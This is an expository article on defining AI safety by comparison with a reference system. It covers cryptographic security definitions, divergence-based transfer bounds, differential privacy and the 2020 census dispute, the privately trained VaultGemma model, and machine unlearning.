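# AI safety properties defined by comparison with a reference system

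## What it means to define safety by comparison

A comparative definition of safety requires an AI system to behave almost like a reference system. The reference can be real, such as a language model before its last round of training, or hypothetical, such as the model that would have resulted if one person's records had never entered the training data. Researchers and lawmakers have used comparative definitions for privacy, the removal of data from trained models, copyright protection, harm and acceptable risk. Under an absolute definition, by contrast, a system is safe if the probability of a specified bad event stays below a threshold, such as one in a million.

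Absolute definitions of safety are easier to state than comparative ones but much harder to use, because someone has to specify the bad events and then measure how often they happen. Engineers can specify them for a lift or a pressure valve, but nobody can list everything that would count as bad for a system that writes text, runs code and sends messages. Measurement is also difficult. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure for each event on the list.

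Many people who could never finish such a list can still point to something they trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Their designers keep them close to the behaviour of trusted humans, who need only avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear. Closeness to these humans covers every event at once, including events that nobody has thought of.

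A safety property defined by comparison has four parts: a system M, a reference system R, a distance between them, and a bound on that distance. One can usually derive a transfer bound from the last two, which is an inequality that limits how likely a bad event is under M in terms of how likely it is under R. The comparison alone doesn't establish how dangerous M is, because if R causes the bad event half the time, M may do so too. An absolute conclusion about M also requires knowing how likely the event is under R. Comparison is appealing in large part because R may have a long record from which to estimate this.

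### Origins in cryptography

Cryptographers ran into the problem with absolute definitions in the early 1980s. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) stated its goal absolutely, requiring that an adversary who sees the encrypted message cannot obtain any information about the original. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), uses a comparison instead: whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about the message given the encrypted text, the adversary can also efficiently compute without it. Cryptographers call this property semantic security. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) points out that Dalenius's 1977 privacy goal for statistical databases has a similar with-and-without form.

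*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that the requirement that an adversary "learn nothing" is hard to make exact, because the adversary may already know things about the message, such as that it is in English. No encryption scheme can take that knowledge away, so the definition accounts for it through a comparison. For every efficient adversary who receives the encrypted text, there must be an efficient counterpart who receives only the message's length and the adversary's side information. The adversary's chance of guessing any given fact about the message may exceed the counterpart's only by a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the security parameter, which sets, among other things, the length of the keys.

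Proving that a scheme meets this definition means building the counterpart. The counterpart generates a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, gives the result to the adversary and repeats the adversary's answer. If the adversary did noticeably worse on the zeros than on the real message, that difference could be used to tell the two encryptions apart, and the scheme's security rests on the assumption that nobody can do this efficiently.

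Protocols in which several parties compute something together from private inputs need a richer reference. Cryptographers imagine an incorruptible trusted party. Each party secretly gives it an input, and it computes the result and returns each party's part. A real protocol, which runs without the trusted party, is secure if an adversary can do no more damage in it than in the imagined process. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) traces this idea to *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987). The 1987 paper showed, under a standard assumption, that parties with an honest majority can compute any function with this kind of security, so that no minority learns more than its own inputs and the function's value reveal.

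An example from Canetti (2000), *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, shows what the comparison adds to a list of requirements. Alice and Bob each hold a secret bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the answer. The protocol preserves secrecy, since either of them could work out the other's bit from the answer anyway. It is also correct, since the answer always fits the bit that Bob contributes. But Bob sees Alice's bit before he chooses his own, so he can force either answer. If a trusted party computed the answer instead, Bob would have to choose his bit without seeing Alice's, so the protocol fails the comparison even though it meets both requirements. One could add a third requirement to rule this out, and presumably more after that, but Canetti considered that approach "difficult and error-prone", if possible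 at all.

A flaw in the ideal process is also a flaw in the guarantee. Dwork and Naor note that if the function the parties compute gives away a secret, a perfectly secure protocol for computing it gives away the same secret. Sometimes cryptographers weaken the reference on purpose. With two parties, no protocol can in general ensure that both receive their output. The standard definition, as Lindell describes it, therefore lets the adversary in the ideal process take its own output and then stop the trusted party from answering the honest side. A real protocol with that defect can still count as secure. This is reasonable when everyone knows about the concession, but it means that "as good as the ideal" can be a modest claim.

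### Three distances and their transfer bounds

Suppose R is the behaviour of experienced human administrators who look after a company's computers, and M is an AI agent that does the same job. Each has a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a day. An event is a set of outcomes. Let B be the event that the day ends with all the company's backups deleted, and let R(B) and M(B) be its probabilities under R and M. Suppose R(B) is one in a million.

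**Max-divergence.** Take an event, divide its probability under M by its probability under R, and search for the event with the largest ratio. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the max-divergence of M from R, in units called nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 and 10 nats to a factor of about 22,026. The transfer bound is immediate. If no event has a ratio above e^ε, then B has no such ratio either:

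M(B) ≤ e^ε · R(B)

With a limit of 10 nats, the agent deletes the backups with probability at most 22,026 in a million, or about 2.2%. That is a poor guarantee for backups, but the bound scales with R. If the administrators take some other action a thousand times less often than they delete backups, the bound on the agent's probability of taking that action is also a thousand times lower.

**KL divergence.** Instead of the largest log ratio, take the average one, and weight each outcome x by how often M produces it:

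KL(M‖R) = Σ M(x) · ln( M(x) / R(x) )

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a max-divergence limit of 10 nats also keeps the KL divergence within 10 nats. The reverse does not hold, and the transfer bound shows how badly it fails. To derive it, sort all outcomes into two bins, "backups deleted" and "backups intact". Merging outcomes can only lower the KL divergence, because it discards detail that might tell the two systems apart (the formal statement is the log-sum inequality). Write m for M(B) and r for R(B). Then

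m · ln(m/r) + (1 − m) · ln( (1 − m)/(1 − r) ) ≤ KL(M‖R)

If r is one in a million and the limit is 10 nats, the largest m that satisfies the inequality is about 0.76. An agent can reach this ceiling by deleting the backups on 76% of days and behaving on the rest exactly as the administrators do when they delete nothing. The deletion days contribute 10.34 nats to its average log ratio (the first term), and the other days contribute −0.34 (the second). To get the 2.2% ceiling from a KL limit, a designer would have to set the limit at about 0.2 nats.

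A looser but simpler form of the inequality gives m ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/r). The bound depends on the event's rarity only through a logarithm, so even extreme caution by the administrators does little to lower it.

**Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference, by subtraction, between the probabilities that M and R give to the same event. Again the transfer bound follows at once, since B is one of the events over which the maximum runs:

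M(B) ≤ R(B) + δ

With δ = 0.1 the ceiling is 10.0001%. It would be 10% if the administrators never deleted a backup at all.

The differences widen as the event gets rarer under R:

| Limit on the distance | Ceiling on M(B) if R(B) is one in a million | Ceiling on M(B) if R(B) is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, 10 nats | 2.2% | 0.0000022% |
| KL divergence, 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
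| Total variation distance, 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

Total variation seems to do well in the middle column only because 0.1 happens to be smaller than 0.76. It is unsuitable for rare disasters unless δ is tiny. Cryptographers use it too, and Canetti defines it under the name of statistical distance, but the strong form of closeness there requires a negligible δ. A cryptographer can usually make δ smaller by raising the security parameter, while an AI developer has no comparable way to shrink the gap between an agent and a human administrator. An agent pursuing a flawed reward also uses the permitted difference badly, since Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit it makes only the actions that are optimal for that reward more likely.

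All of these inequalities apply to good and bad events alike. If the administrators find a brilliant repair once in a million days, a max-divergence limit of 10 nats also caps the agent's chance of making that repair at 2.2% on any given day. Cohen and colleagues openly accept that an agent that must stay close to human behaviour may never perform as well as a superhuman agent could.

### Which way the divergence runs

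Whether KL divergence offers any protection depends on the order in which the two systems are compared. KL(M‖R) weights the log ratio for each outcome by the outcome's probability under the agent, M. If the agent often does something that the administrators, R, almost never do, a large weight multiplies a large log ratio and the divergence is high. KL(R‖M) uses the probabilities under R as weights, so an outcome that the administrators almost never produce counts for almost nothing, however often the agent produces it.

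Suppose the agent deletes the backups every second day and otherwise copies the administrators. Then KL(M‖R) is about 6.2 nats, while KL(R‖M) is about 0.69. Under a limit of 10 nats on KL(R‖M), the agent could delete the backups on 99.995% of days. KL(R‖M) penalises omission, and becomes infinite if the agent never does something that the administrators sometimes do. KL(M‖R) becomes infinite if the agent sometimes does something that the administrators never do, so any outcome that is impossible under R is also impossible under every M at a finite divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues base their case for KL(M‖R) as a safety measure on this property.

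Max-divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, though total variation distance does not. The transfer bound above requires the ratio with M in the numerator. With R in the numerator, the limit would stop the agent from making any event much rarer than the administrators do, which would not help protect the backups.

### Three questions for every comparison

A safety property defined by comparison raises the questions of what the reference system is and whether anyone can build it or estimate how it behaves. Cryptographers never have to build the trusted party they use as a reference, because its rules are short and a proof can work from them. Few reference systems in AI are so simple, and a developer who can neither run the reference system nor estimate its behaviour cannot check how closely their own system matches it.

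Defining safety by comparison requires a reason to think the reference is safe. An adversary who receives no encrypted text can't learn anything from it, so that reference needs no further argument. If the reference is a group of human administrators, the case for their safety rests on their record under the conditions in which they worked.

The strength of a safety guarantee defined by comparison depends on how the definition measures closeness and whether the guarantee holds under repetition. In the example, the choice among the three distances moved the ceiling from 2.2% to 76%. Repetition can weaken the guarantee as much. Canetti describes a protocol by which two parties agree on a secret key, with an added instruction to reply "yes" to any message that contains the correct key and "no" to any other. The instruction is harmless on its own because no outsider can guess the key. But suppose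 the parties then use the key to encrypt an order, either "buy" or "sell", by combining the word with the key bit by bit. An eavesdropper can strip the word "buy" out of the encrypted order, send what remains as a guess at the key, and learn from the reply which order it was.

The more common problem with AI systems is that both KL divergence and max-divergence can add up over an agent's many actions. Even with a limit of 0.1 nats per action, the total can reach 10 nats after 100 actions.

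## Differential privacy and the dataset with one record removed

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. The system under study is the analysis of the full dataset, and the reference system is the same analysis without that person's record. The output may be a table of census counts, the answer to a researcher's query or all the parameters of a language model. Computer scientists arrived at this comparison in 2006, after finding that the requirement set by a simpler and more attractive comparison was impossible to meet.

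### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. His reference system is a world in which nobody can consult the database. Encryption schemes can achieve semantic security, which has a similar form, but Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet his goal.

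They explain the difficulty with a parable. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them little until they look up the Lithuanian average and can work out Gross's exact height. By Dalenius's standard, the database has then breached her privacy, even if it contains no data about her.

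The proof gives a general method for constructing cases like the one in the parable. A database is useful only if its answers tell people something they could not have predicted. Those answers can be written as a string of bits, w. Because w is hard to predict, a standard mathematical tool can extract from it a shorter string, r, that looks random to anyone who has not seen w. If a secret in the data is written as a string y of the same length as r, flipping each bit of y wherever r has a 1 encrypts the secret with r as the key. The result looks random to people without the database, but people with access can obtain w, compute r and undo the flips. Noisy answers do not prevent this, because Dwork and Naor also give a version that recovers the same key from any answers close enough to w.

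Nobody is likely to come across that exact side information, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". They argue that the obstacle is the database's usefulness. An encrypted message has a recipient with a key and an eavesdropper without one, but any user of a database may be the adversary, so whatever users learn from it can also serve as a key.

### The relative promise

In the parable, Gross could not have protected herself by staying out of the database. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, therefore proposed to measure something smaller, the increase in risk that a person incurs by taking part. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record removed, and K a procedure that involves some randomness. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

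Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, the max-divergence between the two output distributions is at most ε in both directions. Later definitions of machine unlearning follow the same pattern, and some researchers have proposed differential privacy as a route to copyright protection.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, so that very improbable outputs may exceed the bound on the ratio. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

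An example from Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, shows what the randomness is for. Jessie is a 52-year-old woman, and her census record brings the number of 52-year-old women in a table to 523. Without it the count would be 522. If the census office published exact counts, anyone who knew about all the other women could work out whether Jessie was among them. Suppose the office instead publishes the true count with probability 1/3, a count that is one too high or one too low with probability 1/6 each, two too high or too low with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step:

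| Published count | 521 | 522 | 523 | 524 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with Jessie's record | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Probability without it | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The two probabilities in each column differ by a factor of exactly 2, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. If an observer knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Jessie is in the count, seeing 523 will raise that estimate to 67%. No other published number could change it more. The average error is 1.3 people whether the true count is 500 or 5 million, so the noise mostly hurts users of small counts.

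The office can prove that its analysis meets the definition without running it on the data with Jessie removed. The definition covers every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record, and the office knows the distribution of its own noise. The reference is considered safe because a record cannot leak from a calculation that never used it, but much else can go wrong in the reference world. Dwork and Naor imagine an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. The insurer may refuse her because of what the database shows about people like her. Differential privacy ensures only that her own record makes little difference to her chances of being covered.

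Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, stresses two further properties. Later processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. When an office makes several releases from the same data, the sum of their ε values is a bound for all of them together. Older methods have no such rule. For example, k-anonymity makes each record look like at least k − 1 others, but two k-anonymous releases of the same dataset can together single out a person.

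Because the ε values of separate releases add up, repeated releases weaken the protection. If the office published Jessie's count 100 times with fresh noise, the total ε would be 69 and the permitted factor 2^100. Privacy would actually be lost, because someone who averaged the 100 numbers could distinguish 523 from 522 more than 99% of the time. The guarantee also weakens as groups get larger. When c people consider withdrawing together, the factor that covers all of them is e^(εc), which is 32 for a family of five and a single release of the noisy count. Dwork and Naor accept this because the database exists to reveal facts about large groups.

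### Ada's data and Ada's health

An analysis can satisfy the definition and still reveal a lot about a participant. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) show this with an example in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherits his genes partly from Ada, so his answer carries information about her health, and that information stays in the dataset even if she withdraws.

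Tschantz and colleagues distinguish Ada's health from the entry she adds to the dataset, and describe two ways of measuring what difference either one makes. One is to compare the cases in which Ada's entry is "yes" with those in which it is "no". Byron's entry is more often "yes" when Ada's is, so both entries contribute to the difference in the output, which can exceed what ε allows. The other is to change Ada's entry and leave all the others alone. The effect on the output then comes from her entry alone, and ε bounds it however closely the participants are related.

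If the experimenter could change Ada's health itself, before Byron's birth, both her entry and Byron's might change. Suppose the survey publishes a noisy count like Jessie's, and Byron has the disease whenever Ada does. Changing her health then changes the true count by two, and the factor between the output distributions rises from 2 to 4.

This cleared up a long disagreement among researchers about whether differential privacy makes a tacit assumption, either that people's records are independent or that the adversary already knows all records but one. According to Tschantz and colleagues, limiting what people can learn about Ada from the output requires such an assumption, but limiting the effect of her entry does not. They borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Frank McSherry between secrets "from you" and secrets "about you". Differential privacy protects the first kind. Ada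 may well care more about the second kind, which staying out of the survey would not protect.

### The census dispute

The same distinction led to a public dispute when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. The law forbids the Bureau from publishing data that would let a reader identify a respondent's answers. From 1990 to 2010 it relied on swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different places. In April 2021 it ran the 2010 data through its new system and released the results so outsiders could test them.

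Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data*, used these tables to predict the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their method starts from how common a voter's name is in each racial group and then adjusts for the racial make-up of the voter's census block. North Carolina's voter file includes each voter's self-reported race, so they could check the predictions. Using last names, the method was wrong for 15.1% of voters with both the original 2010 tables and tables protected at an ε of 12.2. When they added first and middle names, the error was 10.0% with the original tables and 9.9% with the protected ones. A much stricter ε of 4.5 raised these errors only to 15.6% and 10.3%. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system may do no more than swapping to prevent accurate predictions of sensitive attributes.

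An earlier draft had already drawn a sharp reply from Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). They compared the predictions to an inference about a 40-year-old smoker, Mr S. Medical studies that ended before his birth showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that he is at higher risk. Calling this a breach of his privacy, they wrote, would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". A voter's predicted ethnicity can change when she moves house, so in their view the prediction describes how names and places relate to ethnicity in the population, not her. They took the unchanged error rates as evidence that the new system worked, since it had protected individuals and kept the tables useful.

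The two groups used different reference worlds. Bun and colleagues chose one in which the census goes ahead without this voter's record. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, agreed that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, and that some of their draft's language had been too strong. But they compared the protected tables with a world that has no detailed census tables. In that world, predictions from last names alone give the wrong race for 40.9% of the same voters, compared with 15.5% when tables protected at the Bureau's final setting are available. They also quote a report that the Bureau had commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON argued that, since everyone is supposed to be in the census, the risk that matters is that the published data help an adversary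 infer people's characteristics more accurately.

The impossibility theorem supports Bun and colleagues. No useful census can guarantee that its tables add nothing to what people could infer without them, and a table of race by block would almost certainly help someone guess race from an address. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bureau, object to the comparison with a world without the data because it treats everything a study teaches as a violation. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin and colleagues, 2023) compared several definitions of disclosure against a list of desirable properties and found that none satisfied all of them. Definitions based on comparison with a dataset that lacks the person's record satisfied the most, and absolute measures of disclosure risk, which Kenny and colleagues had defended, satisfied the fewest.

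Kenny and colleagues still have a strong case against how the Bureau used the definition. Its final setting was an ε of 19.61, which permits a factor of more than 328 million. Even against the reference that Bun and colleagues prefer, that bound rules out almost nothing about an attribute with few possible values. JASON reached much the same view in its report. *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, a 2024 letter by Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, added that the Bureau had justified the new system with an experiment in reconstructing individual records, and that this experiment did not measure disclosure by comparison with a dataset lacking the person's record either.

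The error rates are weaker evidence than either side suggests. In a block with hundreds of residents, one person's answer barely affects the racial make-up, so the prediction really is about the population. In a block with three residents, the make-up contains nearly the same information as the residents' answers. An average over 5.8 million voters is therefore poor evidence of how well the noise protects people in such small blocks.

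On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned the practice. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), the order declares any use of added noise "inconsistent with the Department's policies". The Bureau must instead coarsen its tables by rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures as a last resort. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers in the field, shows how coarse tables can reveal confidential figures. In the post's example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The tables give total beer-related employment for each town, and total brewing and total bottling employment for the county, so no figure describes a single firm. But someone who knows how many people the North Bend brewery employs, perhaps because it is a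 public company, can subtract that number from the North Bend total to get the staff of the town's bottling company, and from the county's brewing total to get the staff of the South Bend brewery. As with the remark about Terry Gross, outside knowledge combined with published statistics reveals private information. Coarsening also has no equivalent of ε, so the Bureau cannot add up the privacy loss across tables to tell when one more would reveal too much.

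### A language model trained with differential privacy

Language models can memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them word for word. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model of one billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. The training text is divided into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each sequence, the training procedure computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model predicts that sequence better. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of each sequence. It then averages the gradients of roughly 518,000 sequences, adds random noise and updates the parameters. After 100,000 such updates, the procedure guarantees an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. This means that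 the probability of any outcome is at most e², or about 7.4, times what it would have been without that sequence, plus δ.

Even this δ is not small for a dataset this large. The 13 trillion tokens of training text would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so publishing one at random would satisfy the stated guarantee. VaultGemma's noise doesn't fail in that all-or-nothing way. As Kifer and colleagues explain, each pair of ε and δ is one point on a curve, and the same training run also satisfies pairs with a larger ε and a smaller δ.

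To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed a tenth of the text to differ. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of their training text. Finding no matches in about a million trials suggests a rate below about three in a million for this kind of prompt, though other attacks might extract more.

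The protection made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24, while the comparable unprotected model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 39.75. GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 6.00. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short description, VaultGemma scored 39.09, Gemma 3 1B scored 61.04, and GPT-2 scored 47.91. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training yields models about as useful as unprotected ones from five years earlier.

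Much depends on the privacy unit, the piece of data whose removal defines the comparison. For VaultGemma it is one sequence, while people who worry about privacy usually have a document in mind, or everything about themselves. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and each copy counts as a separate unit. The rule for groups gives the guarantee for the whole document:

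- with one copy, the factor is e², about 7.4;
- with two copies, it is e⁴, about 55;
- with seven copies, it is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million.

δ grows too, to about 0.00002 for seven copies. These are worst-case figures from a general rule, and a direct analysis of the training noise might improve on them. On the other hand, seven is not a strict ceiling, because the procedure can split one document over several sequences. A person whose address appears on a hundred web pages has no meaningful guarantee at all.

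Whether a factor of 1.2 million matters depends on how easily one could guess the secret without the document. Suppose the document contains a random 16-digit number. A model trained without it would produce that number about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, and multiplying by 1.2 million still leaves only about one chance in 8 billion, far less than the allowance for δ. Suppose instead that the document reveals that a named person has a certain disease, and that a model trained without it would state this 1% of the time. With a single copy, the limit is 7.4%. With seven copies, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it imposes no limit. This may help explain how a model with such a loose guarantee for repeated documents can show no word-for-word copying, since a 50-token passage is about as hard to guess as a long random number.

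Cyffers makes a related point with a survey that sometimes replaces people's answers with random ones. If the survey reports the true answer 75% of the time, ε is about 1.1 when there are two possible answers and about 9.3 when people choose among 3,790 emoji. An ε that seems alarmingly high can therefore be harmless when there are thousands of possible answers.

### The cost in facts

The bound also limits useful outputs, because a language model's knowledge consists largely of details that few documents mention. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles, split these into single claims and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. The figures were 43.2% and 51.9%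 on topics in AI, and 22.0% and 26.6% on a random selection of older articles. The larger version of GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the scientific topics, almost the same as VaultGemma, although its training ended before those articles were written.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary places, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 occurrences per pass. At 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even with 60 occurrences. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, but the reason for the result is general. The training procedure has no way to distinguish a fact that appears in one document from a secret that appears in one document. The noise also spreads probability over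 more candidate words, so the model often states something false instead of omitting a fact it failed to learn.

### What a small epsilon can hide

Most developers who use differential privacy for language models avoid much of this drawback by applying it only when they fine-tune a model on sensitive data. By then, the model has already learned general knowledge from web text without that protection. Ramesh and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb what a model had already learned.

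Tramèr and colleagues objected to the practice in 2024. As Sinha and colleagues relay the argument, the web text may contain sensitive personal information, and a model that memorised it before the private stage will not lose it afterwards. The word "private" then applies only to the fine-tuning data. The comparison does not reveal this problem, because its reference system is a model with the same unprotected pretraining and one fewer fine-tuning record. A phone number memorised from the web is present in both models and adds nothing to the distance between them. The fact that the text was already public is a weak defence. Cyffers gives the example of an inventor's contact details, which are public as part of a patent, but it can still feel like a violation when a language model brings them up in a targeted advertisement.

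VaultGemma avoids this objection because its guarantee covers pretraining. Developers who want both a small ε and a capable model have a strong incentive to leave pretraining out of the guarantee. Cyffers calls this a way of gaming the measure, and notes that in some image-recognition studies the supposedly public data overlapped with the data researchers treated as private.

Cyffers argues that a common criticism of differential privacy, that nobody knows what value of ε to choose, is no longer fair, because the hard part is judging the risk in a particular situation, which any rigorous method requires. People accepted modest values of ε long before the theory existed. In a 1965 survey method, respondents flipped coins to decide whether to answer a sensitive question truthfully, which amounts to an ε of about 1.1.

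The census partly supports this view. The Bureau tried values of ε from 4.5 to 19.61, and Kenny and colleagues suspected in 2021 that no value would be both strict enough for privacy and loose enough for drawing electoral districts. A different measure of privacy would not have removed that conflict. But Cyffers's defence works only if people compare values of ε for the same privacy unit, and published values often refer to different ones. If someone's writing fills ten training sequences, an ε of 2 per sequence allows a factor of up to 485 million for all their writing, while an ε of 10 covering everything they contributed would allow about 22,000.

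## Machine unlearning and the model retrained without the data

Developers have to build differential privacy into training from the start, but many requests to remove data arrive when a model is already in use. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that the question is still open.

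Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples, called the forget set, from a trained model. The reference system is the retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced without the forget set. Anyone with the data, the code and enough computing power can build it, which is rare for a reference system in AI. But retraining a large language model is too expensive to repeat for every removal request, so unlearning methods try to get the same result at lower cost.

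### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, let F be the forget set, and let U be an unlearning method. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

Exact unlearning requires an unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. The definition compares distributions rather than single models because training involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights, sees its data in a random order and often runs on parallel hardware whose timing varies, so two training runs on the same data produce different models.

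Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the distributions. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most common version, which requires the (ε, δ) inequality from differential privacy to hold in both directions for every set of possible models. The transfer bound also applies, with the retrained model as the reference.

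A model trained with differential privacy satisfies this definition without any unlearning. If asked to delete one of VaultGemma's training sequences, Google could leave the model unchanged, and it would still be within an ε of 2 of the retrained model. As with repeated documents, the guarantee weakens quickly when a request covers several sequences. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because they want a deleted record to have no influence. Differential privacy achieves that only when ε is zero, and then the model cannot learn anything from its data.

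### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues achieve exact unlearning by limiting in advance how much of the training each record can affect. Their method divides the training data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' predictions by voting. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the record, because the other models never saw it. Within each shard, the developer also adds the data in slices and saves the model before adding each one, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the record was added.

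With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on a twentieth of the data, and slicing saves about a third of that work on average. The savings shrink as requests accumulate, because eight requests that arrive together typically fall in about seven of the 20 shards. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

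The method did much worse on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task with 1,000 classes. It was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the correct answer was among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Models trained on a small part of a difficult dataset are weak, and voting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two percentage points, but fast deletion then covers only the data added after that starting point. Similarly, when developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

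Exact unlearning is exact only relative to its reference system, here a group of 20 small models retrained without the record. The definition doesn't require the group to be as good as one large model trained on all the data. A developer can therefore reduce the compute needed for deletion by choosing a training procedure that gives worse results from the start. The developer also has to choose that procedure before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add this kind of deletion to an already trained model such as Llama 3 405B, Meta's large language model.

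### Testing against a distribution

The guarantee of sharded training follows from the procedure, so a developer who runs it correctly does not need a statistical test. Most other methods adjust the weights of the finished model, and someone then has to check how close the result is to a retrained model. Retrained models also differ from each other, so the tester has to find out whether the unlearned model differs from them by more than they differ among themselves. This requires many retrained models, and even one may be too expensive to train.

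Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turned the comparison into a game like those that cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. The tester chooses the training data and receives the original model.
2. The tester names a forget set.
3. The tester receives two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and has to say which is which.

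An unlearning method passes if no efficient tester can tell the unlearned model from the retrained one more than negligibly better than by guessing. The tester sees both models' weights in the stricter form of the test, and only their answers in the weaker form.

Brimhall and colleagues played this game with four published methods on a small image classifier. One of their two tests used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. The other measured the KL divergence between a candidate's outputs and the original model's outputs on slightly blurred versions of the forgotten pictures. The tester was right more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and always right when the forget set was a whole class of pictures. Several methods were detectable because they overcorrected, pushing the membership score below the level that retraining produces.

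These results show that the four methods do not match retraining, but they are weaker evidence that traces of the forgotten data remain. The tester has the original model, and unlearned models tend to resemble it more than retrained ones do. Sharded training would lose the stricter game for the same reason, even though it removes all influence of the deleted record. After one deletion, 19 of its 20 models are exact copies of the originals, while a full retraining would have started all 20 from new random weights. The game therefore also requires the unlearned model to show no sign of having come from the original, which exact unlearning does not.

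Brimhall and colleagues proved that no deterministic unlearning method can pass the test when training is random, because the tester can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidate models matches the result.

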